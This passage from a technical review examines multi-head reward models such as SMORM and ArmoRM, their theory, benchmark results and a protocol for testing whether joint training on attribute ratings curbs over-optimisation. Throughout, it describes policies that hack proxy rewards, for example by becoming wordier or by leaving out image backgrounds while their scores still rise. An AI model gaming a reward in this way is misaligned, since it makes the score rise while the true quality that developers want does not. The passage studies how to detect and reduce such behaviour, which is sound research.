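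The calculation also ignores the fact that the attribute heads must be learned. In the one-parameter example, the ratings helped because the factor of 0.5 was known. If the head has to learn that factor, the ratings determine only its product with θ. A product of 0.5 could mean a factor of 0.5 and a θ of 1, or a factor of 0.25 and a θ of 2, so the ratings add no information about θ. In a real network, many responses and several heads share the same features, and ratings can reveal which features matter, but the gain is still smaller than the proof implies.

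### Negative relations and bias

The contributions in Theorem 2 are squared, so a negatively related attribute counts as much as a positively related one. In the earlier gradient example, two attribute heads whose weights had dot products of 0.6 and −0.6 with those of the preference head pushed the preference score in opposite directions, but in Theorem 2 each contributes 0.36. The researchers use a positive relation between attributes and preferences to show that the extra information is above zero, but a negative relation would show the same thing.

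This is not an error if the model is correct, meaning that some setting of its parameters predicts every kind of label without systematic error. Any label related to the shared parameters is then useful, including a rating that falls as quality rises. But the theorem cannot be used to separate helpful attributes from harmful ones, because its assumptions rule out harm.

Harm becomes possible when the two kinds of label favour different values of the shared parameters. Return to the one-parameter backbone, and suppose that the true value for predicting quality is 1. The preference labels point to 1, but the ratings reward a misleading feature and point to 0.6. Each set carries 100 units of information:

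| | Preferences only | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Squared bias | 0 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Squared error, excluding label noise | 0.01 | 0.045 |

Joint training halves the variance, as the theorem predicts, but makes the squared error 4.5 times as large. If instead the preferences were biased and the ratings were good, the ratings could correct the preferences, and joint training would help. Fisher information explains neither the larger error nor this possible improvement.

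This kind of bias drives over-optimisation. Reducing variance does not remove the bias, just as averaging more reward models does not remove an error they all share.

### The best case for the theory

The idea behind Theorem 2 is sound. If two datasets depend on the same features and neither is misleading, a model that learns from both should estimate those features better. The benefit could be greatest on unfamiliar responses. In the earlier last-layer example, the response with an unfamiliar feature had an uncertainty of 2.24, which would fall to 0.49 if ratings added 100 units of information about that feature. A policy would then be less likely to find a large accidental error there.

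Theorem 1 is also useful as a description of a trained model. If c is clearly positive and the remainder stays small on responses from an optimised policy, the policy cannot raise its preference score much without raising its attribute scores. If the ratings are trustworthy, this is some evidence against reward hacking. Both arguments depend on facts about the labels and the policy's responses, which a developer has to check by experiment.

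*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) gives a proof in which sharing a backbone does matter. The planner has three roles: Actor, Judge and Editor. The researchers consider only small parameter changes that let the Actor gain reward by hacking without affecting the Judge or Editor. If these two roles constrain every direction in the backbone, as the researchers assume, the Actor can exploit only the parameters of its own head, which are far fewer.

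The result depends mostly on that assumption. Applied to SMORM, it would require HelpSteer2's 106,810 ratings to constrain all of the roughly 2 billion directions in the backbone's parameter space. The proof also concerns changes to the planner's own parameters, whereas a policy exploits a fixed reward model by changing the responses it generates.

### What a useful theorem would have to bound

Define a response's error as its proxy reward minus its true quality. Then

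gain in true quality = gain in proxy reward − rise in average error

Both gains are measured from the starting policy to the optimised one. A useful theorem would put a limit on the rise in average error and show that the limit is lower with joint training.

Best-of-n sampling shows what this would take. Let s be the standard deviation of the error among the starting policy's responses to a prompt. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

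rise in average error ≤ s × (n − 1)/√(2n − 1)

The multiplier is 1.1 for n = 4 and 14.2 for n = 405. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, the best of 405 responses scores about 3 standard deviations above average. For n = 405, the inequality therefore guarantees an improvement in true quality only if s is below about 0.2 standard deviations of the proxy reward. This condition is demanding, but s includes errors that every retrained model would share, unlike the squared error in Theorem 2. Proving that joint training lowers s would give a guarantee against over-optimisation, at least for modest n.

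Such a proof would also have to assume something about answers that the labels do not cover. If no label involves an answer longer than 1,000 words, the data are consistent both with people liking such answers and with people disliking them. No reward model can be right in both cases, however many heads it has.

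## What the experiments on joint training found

SMORM's designers optimised policies against it while tracking a gold score, and also measured how often it ranked fixed pairs of responses correctly. Only the first kind of test bears directly on over-optimisation. SMORM did well in it, with no reported fall in its gold score, but nearly all of the evidence comes from one paper, *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*.

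### The optimisation tests

The policy was always Gemma 2B. The gold model was a 7B Mistral model trained on the whole of Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs. For PPO, the researchers trained the policy for one epoch on 20,000 Unified-Feedback samples, with no KL penalty. For best-of-n, they used 1,000 other prompts and raised n from 1 to 405, which corresponds to a KL divergence of up to 5 nats.

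In the in-distribution tests, the reward models were trained on 20,000 Unified-Feedback pairs, so their training prompts came from the same source as the policy's. In the out-of-distribution tests, they were trained on Skywork80K, a different preference dataset. In both cases, SMORM was also trained on HelpSteer2's attribute ratings.

The comparison included an ordinary reward model with one preference head, GRM (which keeps predicting text), ODIN (which has a length head that is discarded), and two separately trained models, one for preferences and one for attributes, whose scores the researchers combined. The table shows how the gold score changed.

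| Test | One head | GRM | ODIN | Separate models | SMORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution, 2B, PPO | Poor | Rose | Fell | Rose | Highest |
| Out-of-distribution, 2B, best-of-n | Above the separate models | Fell | Rose slightly | Rose | Highest |
| In-distribution, PPO | Rose slowly, then fell | Rose fast, then fell | – | – | Rose throughout |
| In-distribution, 2B, best-of-n | Fell | Rose slowly, then levelled off | – | – | Rose throughout |
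| Out-of-distribution, 7B, both | No clear decline | No clear decline | – | – | Highest |

The best-of-n result in the second row is the strongest evidence that sharing a backbone matters. Adding scores from a separate attribute model gave worse results than using the preference model alone, because the attribute model was weak. SMORM's preference score, used without attribute scores, beat both. The ratings therefore seem to have helped by changing the backbone's features. In the same test, the ordinary reward model did better than GRM and ODIN, two methods designed to improve on it.

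With 7B reward models and out-of-distribution prompts, the gold score did not clearly decline with either the ordinary reward model or GRM. SMORM still reached a higher gold score, so it was a better reward model, but there was no over-optimisation for it to prevent. The paper's claim that existing methods fail on out-of-distribution prompts therefore depends on the 2B results.

The best-of-n tests also stop fairly early, at 5 nats, whereas Gao and colleagues went up to about 10. On the scale that Gao and colleagues used, 5 nats corresponds to d = 2.24. If a gold score followed their best-of-n formula and peaked at d = 3, or 9 nats, it would rise throughout these tests and decline later.

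The gold score is also a weaker measure here because the SMORM paper does not say that the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels, whereas Gao and colleagues trained theirs that way. In the out-of-distribution tests, optimising against a proxy trained on Skywork80K could lower the gold score partly because the preferences in the two datasets differ. This applies to all the proxies, so comparing them is still informative, but a falling curve is harder to interpret.

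This difference might also explain why GRM's gold score eventually fell during in-distribution PPO here but rose in its designers' experiments, which did use the gold model's labels.

### Win rates after PPO

The researchers also used GPT-4o to compare responses from the trained policies on 500 Unified-Feedback prompts. Each row shows how the policy trained on SMORM's preference score did against another policy.

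| Reward model training data | Opponent's reward model | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 ratings | One head | 75.7% | 0.5% | 23.8% |
| 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 ratings | GRM | 69.5% | 0.4% | 30.1% |
| 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback ratings | One head | 71.3% | 0.7% | 28.0% |
| 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback ratings | GRM | 65.7% | 0.7% | 33.6% |

With 500 prompts, sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain these margins. Win rates were lower with more preference pairs, as one would expect if ratings matter less when preferences are plentiful. But the drop is barely larger than sampling error, and the source of the ratings also changed.

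Response length may account for part of the advantage. GPT-4o was instructed to rate "harmlessness, helpfulness, and level of detail", and a longer answer usually contains more detail. The paper doesn't report response lengths for these policies. The win rates were also measured only at the end of training. If the policy trained with the ordinary reward model had already passed its peak by then, stopping it earlier would have made it a stronger opponent.

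### A diagnosis by SMORM's own heads

The researchers scored the policies' responses on the five HelpSteer2 attributes to find out what the policies had learned. Training against the ordinary reward model raised complexity and verbosity but lowered helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Training against SMORM's preference score raised all five.

The scores came from SMORM's attribute heads, which share a backbone with the preference head that trained the second policy. A response that exploits an error in the shared features could therefore raise the preference and attribute scores together, so the second result is weak evidence that the responses improved. The first result is more credible because that policy never trained against SMORM, and the gold model also gave its responses low scores. Human raters, or an attribute model with a different backbone, would have given a more independent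 assessment.

The paper counts the rise in verbosity under SMORM as an improvement, although it suggests only that the policy's answers became wordier.

### Accuracy on fixed pairs

Joint training also improved accuracy on RewardBench. The table lists each backbone with two combinations of preference pairs and ratings. The attribute columns use the mean of the attribute scores.

| Backbone and training data | One preference head | Best rival | SMORM, preference head | Attribute heads alone | SMORM, attribute heads |
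|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 76.4 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

The preference head scored 3.5 to 9.3 points higher than an ordinary reward model. It beat the best rival, always a version of GRM, by only 0.3 to 1.5 points. The rivals' scores came from Yang and colleagues' paper, which used a learning rate twice as high, so differences this small could be due to the training settings.

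The gains were uneven across categories. With Gemma 2B and 40,000 pairs, more than half of the improvement over a single-head model came from safety, where accuracy rose from 66.2% to 81.1%. But none of HelpSteer2's attributes measures safety. On reasoning, SMORM scored 62.7%, lower than the best version of GRM, which scored 77.0%.

Results on other test sets depend on which GRM scores one uses. On HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs, the SMORM paper reports 77.4% for SMORM and 75.1% for GRM, but Yang and colleagues had reported 78.7% for GRM, which would put GRM ahead. With 400,000 pairs, SMORM led clearly, at 83.2% against about 80% for GRM. On MT-Bench, SMORM's scores of 73.0% and 73.4% equal those Yang and colleagues reported for GRM.

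### Why the attribute heads gained more

The attribute heads gained more than the preference head in every row of the table, and their largest gain was from 66.0 to 79.9. They had more room to improve, since the Gemma heads trained on UltraFeedback alone scored 50.6, and guessing would score 50.

The Mistral result with 40,000 pairs is the most persuasive of the four. Training on preferences alone gave a score of 68.5 and training on ratings alone gave 66.0, while joint training gave 77.8 from the preference head and 79.9 from the attribute heads. Both joint scores are at least nine points higher than the score from either kind of label alone, although the joint model also learned from more data in total.

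The researchers looked for the cause in RM-Bench pairs whose responses share a style but differ in a key piece of information. They subtracted each attribute head's score for the worse response from its score for the better one. For heads trained on ratings alone, the average difference was 0.08 for helpfulness and zero for correctness. After joint training, both were 0.43. The variance of the differences also fell, from 1.29 to 0.11 for the complexity head and from 0.55 to 0.08 for the verbosity head. Because the reward is an average over all the attributes, noise in those two heads could reverse the ranking before joint training.

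Oddly, the jointly trained verbosity head in this analysis scored responses in the opposite direction to HelpSteer2's verbosity ratings. On pairs where the better response was concise and the worse one detailed, it scored the concise response 0.33 higher on average. On pairs where the better response was the detailed one, it scored that response 0.30 lower. The researchers may have flipped the sign without mentioning it, or training on the preference labels may have changed what the head measures. Developers who use attribute scores to explain a reward should check that each head still agrees with its own ratings after joint training.

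### The 7B model that beat a 70B one

On RewardBench, a 7B model scored 89.0 and a 70B baseline scored 88.8. The difference is smaller than the sampling error of about half a point, so the two models are better described as equal, although the paper's abstract highlights the 7B model as outperforming the baseline.

The comparison involves more than joint training, though it would still be impressive for a 7B model to match one ten times its size. The 7B model is the Mistral model that scored 79.9 when the researchers averaged its attribute scores. Adding a gating network like ArmoRM's raised the score by 9.1 points to 89.0. The researchers did not report how much the gating network would add to attribute heads trained alone, so joint training's share of the 89.0 is unknown.

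The two models also learned from different data. Both used HelpSteer2's 20,000 or so rated responses, but the 7B model had 40,000 preference pairs as well. Nor is 88.8 the limit for a 70B model trained on HelpSteer2, since the one in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored 93.0 using only helpfulness ratings. A 340B model trained on HelpSteer2 was also ahead, at 92.0. (The paper's table gives 93.7 for it because the columns in that row have shifted.)

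The 8B version of SMORM is better evidence of data efficiency. Trained on 80,000 preference pairs and HelpSteer2's ratings, it matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4 in the same table. ArmoRM used about 16 times as much data, counting both its ratings and the pairs that trained its gating network.

### The closest matched-data comparison

In most of these tests, SMORM was trained on ratings that the ordinary reward model did not have. The training data were closest to equal in an experiment with a 3B Llama backbone, where UltraFeedback supplied both the ratings and the preference pairs. The researchers made the pairs by combining each response's ratings into one score and preferring the response with the higher score. Both reward models were therefore trained on the same responses, judged by the same annotator, but only SMORM was trained on the ratings themselves.

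| RewardBench category | One head | SMORM, preference head |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Hard chat | 40.7 | 43.4 |
| Safety | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Reasoning | 36.7 | 49.6 |
| Average | 52.9 | 56.4 |

Almost all of the 3.5-point gain came from reasoning problems, where accuracy rose from well below chance to about chance. The ordinary reward model had apparently learned something that misled it on these problems. Joint training removed most of that effect, but the resulting model still could not judge them. The improvement is real, but it is weak evidence of what joint training would do for a competent reward model.

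A second comparison used Skywork80K pairs with HelpSteer2 ratings, which added labels but no new text. SMORM's preference head scored 69.6, compared with 65.8 for a single-head model, and this time the gain spread across all four categories.

The attribute heads improved even when the preference pairs were made from existing ratings and so added no new information. Pairs made from HelpSteer2's ratings raised the heads' RewardBench score from 51.3 to 56.8, and pairs made from UltraFeedback's raised it from 50.0 to 56.3. The benefit must therefore have come from the pairwise loss or from the additional training. The pairwise loss explanation fits Lee and colleagues' finding that such losses ignore differences in how strictly each prompt's responses were rated.

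All of these matched comparisons measure accuracy on fixed pairs. The researchers did not optimise a policy against the 3B models, so there is no matched-data evidence on over-optimisation.

The same limitation applies to the test of loss weights. Accuracy held up across most of the range from 0.01 to 10. If the code adds up HelpSteer2's squared errors without centring the ratings, the weighted attribute loss starts at about 0.4 with the lowest weight and 420 with the highest, compared with a preference loss of 0.69. But the gold-score curves come from the default weight of 1, and other weights that preserve accuracy may not preserve resistance to over-optimisation.

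### Replications and later comparisons

As of early December 2026, there was no known independent replication of SMORM and no known later paper that used it as a baseline. Some later papers allow indirect comparisons.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, used the same Gemma 2B backbone and drew their pairs from Unified-Feedback, without attribute ratings. Their model, BNRM, replaces the linear head with a set of non-negative factors. The backbone predicts how strongly each factor is present in a response, and the reward is a weighted sum of the factors. Training pushes most factors and weights towards zero, to keep the reward from depending on many weak cues. They also tested InfoRM, an earlier method that limits how much information about the response reaches the reward.

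| | RewardBench, 40,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 pairs | RewardBench, 400,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMORM, preference head | 71.0 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 83.2 |
| InfoRM | 71.2 | 83.9 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
| BNRM | 72.5 | 83.6 | 73.2 | 86.4 |

The RewardBench differences are small enough that training settings could explain them, but both methods have a clear lead on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs. Attribute ratings are therefore not necessary for accuracy like SMORM's. Duan and colleagues also report that BNRM's scores stayed in line with the gold reward as KL increased in best-of-n sampling, while the ordinary reward model was hacked. Nobody has compared BNRM and SMORM in the same optimisation test.

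Wang, He and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result for multi-head models in *Diffusion Reward Models*. They trained two 8B policies from the same starting model, one against ArmoRM, which has 19 attribute heads, and the other against the single-head reward model that supplied ArmoRM's frozen backbone. They graded the policies' answers on MT-Bench. The starting model scored 59.4, the policy trained against ArmoRM scored 71.5, and the policy trained against the single-head model scored 73.6. ArmoRM was also less accurate on average across the paper's reward-model benchmarks (62.3 compared with 64.3), although it was more accurate on the original RewardBench.

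This experiment shows that adding attribute heads and a gating network can lead to a worse policy than training with the original single head. It does not test joint training, because ArmoRM's attribute heads never changed the backbone. The final scores also do not show whether either policy had passed its peak.

The same researchers trained a different kind of head on top of ArmoRM's frozen backbone, using ArmoRM's attribute ratings. This head refines random noise in steps into a set of attribute scores, and repeating the process gives a range of plausible scores for each response. The head's benchmark average was 66.2, and the policy trained against it scored 74.8 on MT-Bench. The attribute ratings were therefore useful for training a reward, but ArmoRM's linear heads and gating network did not make the best use of them.

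Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, also train one backbone on preference pairs and UltraFeedback's ratings, but they turn the preferred response's ratings into target weights, so an attribute on which that response scored highly counts as important for the prompt. This can mislead the model, because a preferred response may be very honest even if honesty played no part in the preference. Results for this design are weak evidence about SMORM, whose heads predict the ratings directly.

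### Several value heads in an image generator

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, May 2026) found that training on several rewards at once delayed reward hacking but did not end it. The researchers trained image generators with PPO. When the only reward was GenEval, which checks whether an image meets the prompt's requirements for objects and composition, the generator often drew the right objects but simplified the scene or left out the background. Adding HPS, a human-preference reward, gave richer scenes that still contained the requested objects. With enough training, the shortcuts could still take over, so the researchers recommend stopping early.

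In this study, the critic (the value function in PPO) has several heads on one backbone. Given a half-finished, noisy image, each head predicts one of the rewards that the finished image will get. Separate, fixed programs or models calculate the rewards themselves, so the critic is not a multi-head reward model.

Suppose GenEval scores a finished image 0.9 and HPS scores it 0.3. If the critic had predicted 0.7 and 0.3, PPO would reinforce the steps that led to the higher-than-predicted GenEval score. A more accurate critic helps the generator learn faster, but it doesn't change the image's scores. If neither reward detects a missing background, adding value heads won't penalise it.

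Liang and colleagues gave each reward its own head because the rewards have different scales, and a single shared head made training slow. They credit the reduction in hacking to the second reward. Their evidence for this is mainly example images, and they did not track an independent measure of quality over training.

Joint training may delay hacking partly because each reward rises more slowly. When the researchers trained the larger generator on GenEval, HPS and a text-matching reward together, it reached 0.92 on GenEval, compared with 0.98 when it trained on GenEval alone. Its HPS score was 0.31 instead of 0.36. They had found a similar effect with KL penalties, which slowed the rise in reward but did not prevent much the same hacking once the reward reached the same level.

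## Testing whether the extra heads helped

A multi-head reward model usually differs from an ordinary one in other ways besides its extra heads. SMORM's training also added new ratings, a second loss and, in most tests, new responses. Any of these additions could have produced the better policies, so a fair test needs control models that each isolate one possible cause.

### A test protocol

A developer who has trained a multi-head model can follow these steps, and a reader of someone else's results can use them as a checklist.

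1. Use the same base model, preference pairs, policy, prompts and optimiser settings for every reward model in the comparison.
2. Decide in advance what counts as success, such as a higher peak in the gold score or a smaller fall from the peak at a given KL divergence.
3. Train the multi-head model and each control with five random seeds.
4. Divide each model's rewards by the typical standard deviation among the starting policy's responses to one prompt. Otherwise, a model with larger scores may push the policy harder and weaken the KL penalty.
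5. Optimise a policy against each reward model, saving regular checkpoints, until the gold score has clearly fallen with the ordinary model.
6. Score every checkpoint on new prompts with a gold model from another family, trained on other data, and plot the scores against KL.
7. Ask people to compare the best checkpoints blind, with responses of similar length in random order.

The table lists the controls and whether published work on multi-head models has run them.

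| Control | Explanation it rules out | Run so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-head model trained on the same responses, with ratings converted to pairs | Extra data caused the gain | Partly: SMORM, on fixed pairs only |
| Attribute ratings shuffled between responses | The second loss acted only as regularisation | No, though JRM's test with mismatched critiques was similar |
| Preference and attribute heads on a frozen backbone | Combining scores was enough, without mutual learning | Partly: ArmoRM against its single-head parent, with no jointly trained model |
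| Attribute and preference models trained separately | Two separate models would do as well | Yes: SMORM, with PPO and best-of-n |
| Several training seeds | One run was lucky | Not reported for SMORM; Ahmed and colleagues used three seeds for heads with identical labels |
| Gold model from another family and data source | The gold model shares the proxy's biases | Yes: SMORM's out-of-distribution tests with 2B reward models |
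| Human ratings at the end | Every model involved shares a bias | Not for SMORM; ODIN used eight students |
| Optimisation until the ordinary model's gold score falls | There was no over-optimisation to prevent | Partly: most of SMORM's in-distribution tests, but not its 7B out-of-distribution tests |

Five of the designs need their own trained backbone: the ordinary model, the matched single-head model, the joint model, the shuffled model and the attribute-only model. Training each with five seeds takes 25 runs. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* reports 16 GPU-hours for 40,000 samples, so the 25 runs would take about 400 GPU-hours at that rate, before any policy training. A developer with less compute should keep the matched single-head model and the repeated seeds, because extra data and luck are the most likely alternative explanations for an improvement.

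### Reading the controls

The matched single-head model matters because preference training and rating training normally use different data. Wang and colleagues note in HelpSteer2-Preference that the two methods need labels in incompatible formats, so researchers had lacked matched data for comparing them. Converting ratings to pairs solves this but discards the size of the difference between ratings. A second version of the single-head model should therefore give more weight to pairs with a larger rating gap. If that version performs as well as the joint model, the useful information was the gap, and a single head can learn it.

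Shuffling the ratings tests whether the extra heads help through regularisation, which here means any extra constraint that stops a network from overfitting. The developer randomly reassigns each response's full set of ratings to another response. This preserves the spread of each attribute and the correlations between attributes, but the ratings no longer describe the responses. A joint model that does as well with shuffled ratings as with the real ones has learned nothing useful from the content of the ratings.

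The joint model needs to beat the ordinary model as well as the shuffled one, because false labels can make a model less accurate. Mismatched critiques made JRM much less accurate than no critiques at all, so even useless critiques could have beaten them easily.

A narrower version of the shuffle swaps ratings only between responses to the same prompt, for a random half of the prompts. The heads can still learn which prompts tend to get low ratings, but not which response deserves the higher rating. If a model trained on these ratings keeps most of the gain, the attribute heads were mainly helping the backbone learn about prompts.

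The frozen-backbone control needs no extra backbone training, because the developer freezes the ordinary reward model and fits attribute heads to its features. The control's preference score is identical to the ordinary model's, so the comparison is informative only when the reward includes the attribute scores. If the frozen version with combined scores matches the jointly trained version, mutual learning added nothing.

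Comparing the joint model with separately trained preference and attribute models tests whether sharing a backbone makes the reward more robust. If the separate models produce as good a policy, sharing has only saved compute and memory. In SMORM's best-of-n test with 2B models, the joint model beat the separate ones.

### How much a win rate can prove

In one of SMORM's tests, GPT-4o preferred its policy's answers to those of the policy trained on GRM in 69.5% of comparisons, over 500 prompts. The standard error is

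√(0.695 × 0.305 / 500) = 0.021

and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 4.0 percentage points. If the researchers drew another 500 prompts and compared the same two policies, the win rate would probably fall between about 65% and 74%.

That margin doesn't measure how much the results would vary if they trained the models again. A new seed changes the heads' starting weights, the order of the data and the responses the policy explores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with nearly equal accuracy could differ much more once optimisation began, so this variation may be large.

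Suppose a team repeats the whole experiment five times, with new reward models, new policies and 500 new prompts each time. The win rates are 69.5%, 61%, 66%, 58% and 70.5%. Their mean is 65% and their standard deviation is 5.4 points. With five runs, the 95% margin is

2.78 × 5.4 / √5 = 6.7 points

where 2.78 is the multiplier from the t-distribution, which allows for having estimated the standard deviation from so few runs. The interval runs from 58% to 72%, so the advantage is real in this invented example. But a paper that reported only the first run would have overstated the average by 4.5 points and given too narrow a margin.

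More prompts would not have helped much, because variation between prompts accounts for a standard deviation of about 2.1 points here, compared with about 5 for variation between training runs. With the same standard deviation between runs, the margin would be 13 points for three runs and almost 50 for two, which is why the protocol specifies five.

The judge can add errors that neither kind of repetition reveals. The SMORM paper instructs GPT-4o to ignore the order of the two answers but does not mention swapping them. Judging every pair in both orders takes little extra work and cancels a consistent preference for the first or second answer.

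### Why benchmark accuracy is not enough

Most papers on multi-head reward models emphasise accuracy on fixed pairs of responses, which is much easier to measure than the quality of an optimised policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* had already found that reward models with similar accuracy can produce different policies, and work from 2025 and 2026 shows how different those policies can be.

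*R-Align* (2026) finds that Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two language models that judge responses in writing, have similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The researchers then used each one to train the same 8B policy under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, but with RRM-32B, its average score on those tests collapsed.

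*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained policies against reward models of several sizes and found that a higher RewardBench score did not always produce a better chatbot. The reward model's susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more in these runs. The policy trained against the 7B reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses. With the 72B model, response lengths were much more stable, and the policy scored about 3% higher on a mathematics test.

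Better benchmarks are more accurate predictors of how well a reward model will work in use. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses new prompts from real users and gives reward models four responses to choose from instead of two. Accuracy on it closely tracked the results of best-of-n sampling, but was a less reliable guide to PPO, where results could drop significantly if the reward model and the policy came from different base models. The best model on the leaderboard may therefore be a poor choice for a particular policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a higher correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks.

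Even when the correlation across many reward models is high, some of them can be ranked in the wrong order. A developer choosing between a single-head and a multi-head design needs that one comparison to be right.

Another reason for the gap is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one. The relevant quantity is reward variance, meaning how much the scores vary among the policy's own responses to a prompt. Suppose a policy gives three responses equally often:

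| | True quality | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| Middle response | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Worst response | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly, while B gets one wrong. But B's scores have 1,600 times the variance. If the policy has one adjustable parameter per response, a simple gradient step raises the policy's average quality 20 times as fast with B as with A. B's mistake hardly matters at first, because B scores the best response well above the other two.

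Razin and colleagues also prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. Multiplying A's scores by 40 would remove its disadvantage in the example, so the comparison makes sense only if both models are on a common scale. The proofs assume exact gradients, and some apply only to very simple policies, but experiments with language models of up to 8B parameters showed the same pattern. In some experiments, training on a high-variance proxy produced a better policy than training on the true reward.

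This can mislead a test of a multi-head model. Averaging several heads or taking their minimum can bring the scores of likely responses closer together. The policy then changes more slowly, and if its gold score has not fallen after a fixed number of steps, the reason may be that the policy has not moved far enough. Rescaling the rewards in step 4 reduces this problem at the start of training, but the spread of scores can shrink again as the policy's responses become more alike. Plotting gold scores against KL shows whether one policy moved less than another.

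Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model might distinguish clearly between a weak policy's responses, which vary in quality, yet give nearly equal scores to the uniformly good responses of a strong one. A multi-head model that helped a 2B policy therefore needs to be tested again before a developer uses it with a much stronger policy.

### Checking what a head measures

A head trained on correctness ratings might have learned to predict correctness, confident wording or general quality. The label alone doesn't show which, and different test data can give different answers.

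An informal audit measured how often each of ArmoRM's 19 attribute heads gave the higher score to the response people had preferred. A head passed if it did so on at least 65% of pairs and the difference in its scores was statistically significant.

| Test pairs | Heads that passed |
|---|---|
| 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dialogue dataset | 1 of 19 |
| 2,985 pairs from RewardBench | 17 of 19 |
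| 799 pairs from HelpSteer2 that differed in overall quality | 18 of 19 |

The 18 heads in the first row missed the 65% threshold, but that threshold is well above chance, so a head could miss it and still do better than chance. One of them was right 61.3% of the time, and with 800 pairs the standard error at 50% accuracy is 1.8 points. The helpfulness head, at 42.9%, was clearly below chance.

Even that result may not mean the helpfulness head was wrong. The hh-rlhf dataset mixes pairs in which people chose the more helpful response with pairs in which they chose the less harmful one. In the second kind of pair, a refusal can be the chosen response while being less helpful, and a good helpfulness head should then score it lower. An audit has to separate the two kinds of pair to tell whether the head is bad or the test is unsuitable.

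The audit's most useful test used pairs of HelpSteer2 responses, chosen by their human ratings to test one attribute at a time. The two responses in each pair differed by at least 2 points on that attribute and by no more than 1 point on each of the others.

| Head | Accuracy on hh-rlhf preferences | Accuracy on pairs chosen for that attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.5% |
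| Coherence | 46.9% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 95.0% |

The verbosity head could identify the wordier response almost every time. Its 39% preference accuracy on hh-rlhf shows only that people there tended to prefer the response it scored as less wordy. Preference accuracy is the wrong test for a head that measures style. The complexity figure is less certain because it comes from 35 pairs.

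The other three heads did much worse on their own attributes. On the pairs chosen for helpfulness, several other heads were right 71% or 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the helpfulness head. With 200 pairs, these gaps are within sampling error, but the results provide no evidence that the helpfulness head measures anything distinct. Some head names in the audit, such as "engagement" and "depth", are missing from ArmoRM's published list, so the audit's results for heads outside the table should be treated with caution.

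In the audit, the helpfulness and correctness heads' scores had a correlation of 0.94, the same as the human ratings of these attributes in HelpSteer2. Two accurate heads should agree this closely on ordinary responses, so the high correlation is not a fault in itself. It would be a problem if the heads still agreed when a response was helpful in tone but wrong.

A developer can check whether each head measures its own attribute by building a set of response pairs for each attribute and testing every head on every set. Each head should do better than the others on its own set, or at least as well. The developer can also edit responses and see which scores change. Padding an answer with repetition should raise its verbosity score and leave its correctness score nearly unchanged. Altering one number in a calculation should lower the correctness score without changing the verbosity score.

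Both checks should include newly collected human ratings of responses from a partly optimised policy, because a head that is accurate on its training distribution can still fail on the responses that optimisation produces. Two hundred pairs are enough for a rough check, since the 95% margin of error for a head that is right 80% of the time would be 5.5 percentage points either way.

### Rival remedies at equal cost

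Even if a multi-head model beats an ordinary one, collecting more preference labels might have helped more than collecting ratings. HelpSteer2 required more than 64,000 sets of human ratings. If rating one response takes as long as comparing two, the same effort could produce 64,000 more preference labels. For a developer who starts with 40,000 pairs, Aouad and colleagues' scaling law implies that the extra labels would raise the best achievable gain by only about 4%, if all the data are relevant. Ratings therefore have a good chance of being the better use of that effort, but only a direct comparison can confirm it.

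**More preference training and R2M.** Huang and colleagues compared further preference training with R2M, their method for updating a reward model while the policy trains. R2M feeds the policy's hidden states through a small attention layer, which combines them with the reward model's feature vector before the head scores the response. In every round, R2M treats the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, so it needs no new human labels. It trains only the attention layer and the head on these pairs, which adds little compute.

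The table shows results with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The chat figures are adjusted for response length.

| Reward model | Chat win rate, Llama 3 8B | Summary win rate, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Further preference training | 30.5% | 67.3% |
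| Only the head updated during training | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |
| R2M with noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% | – |

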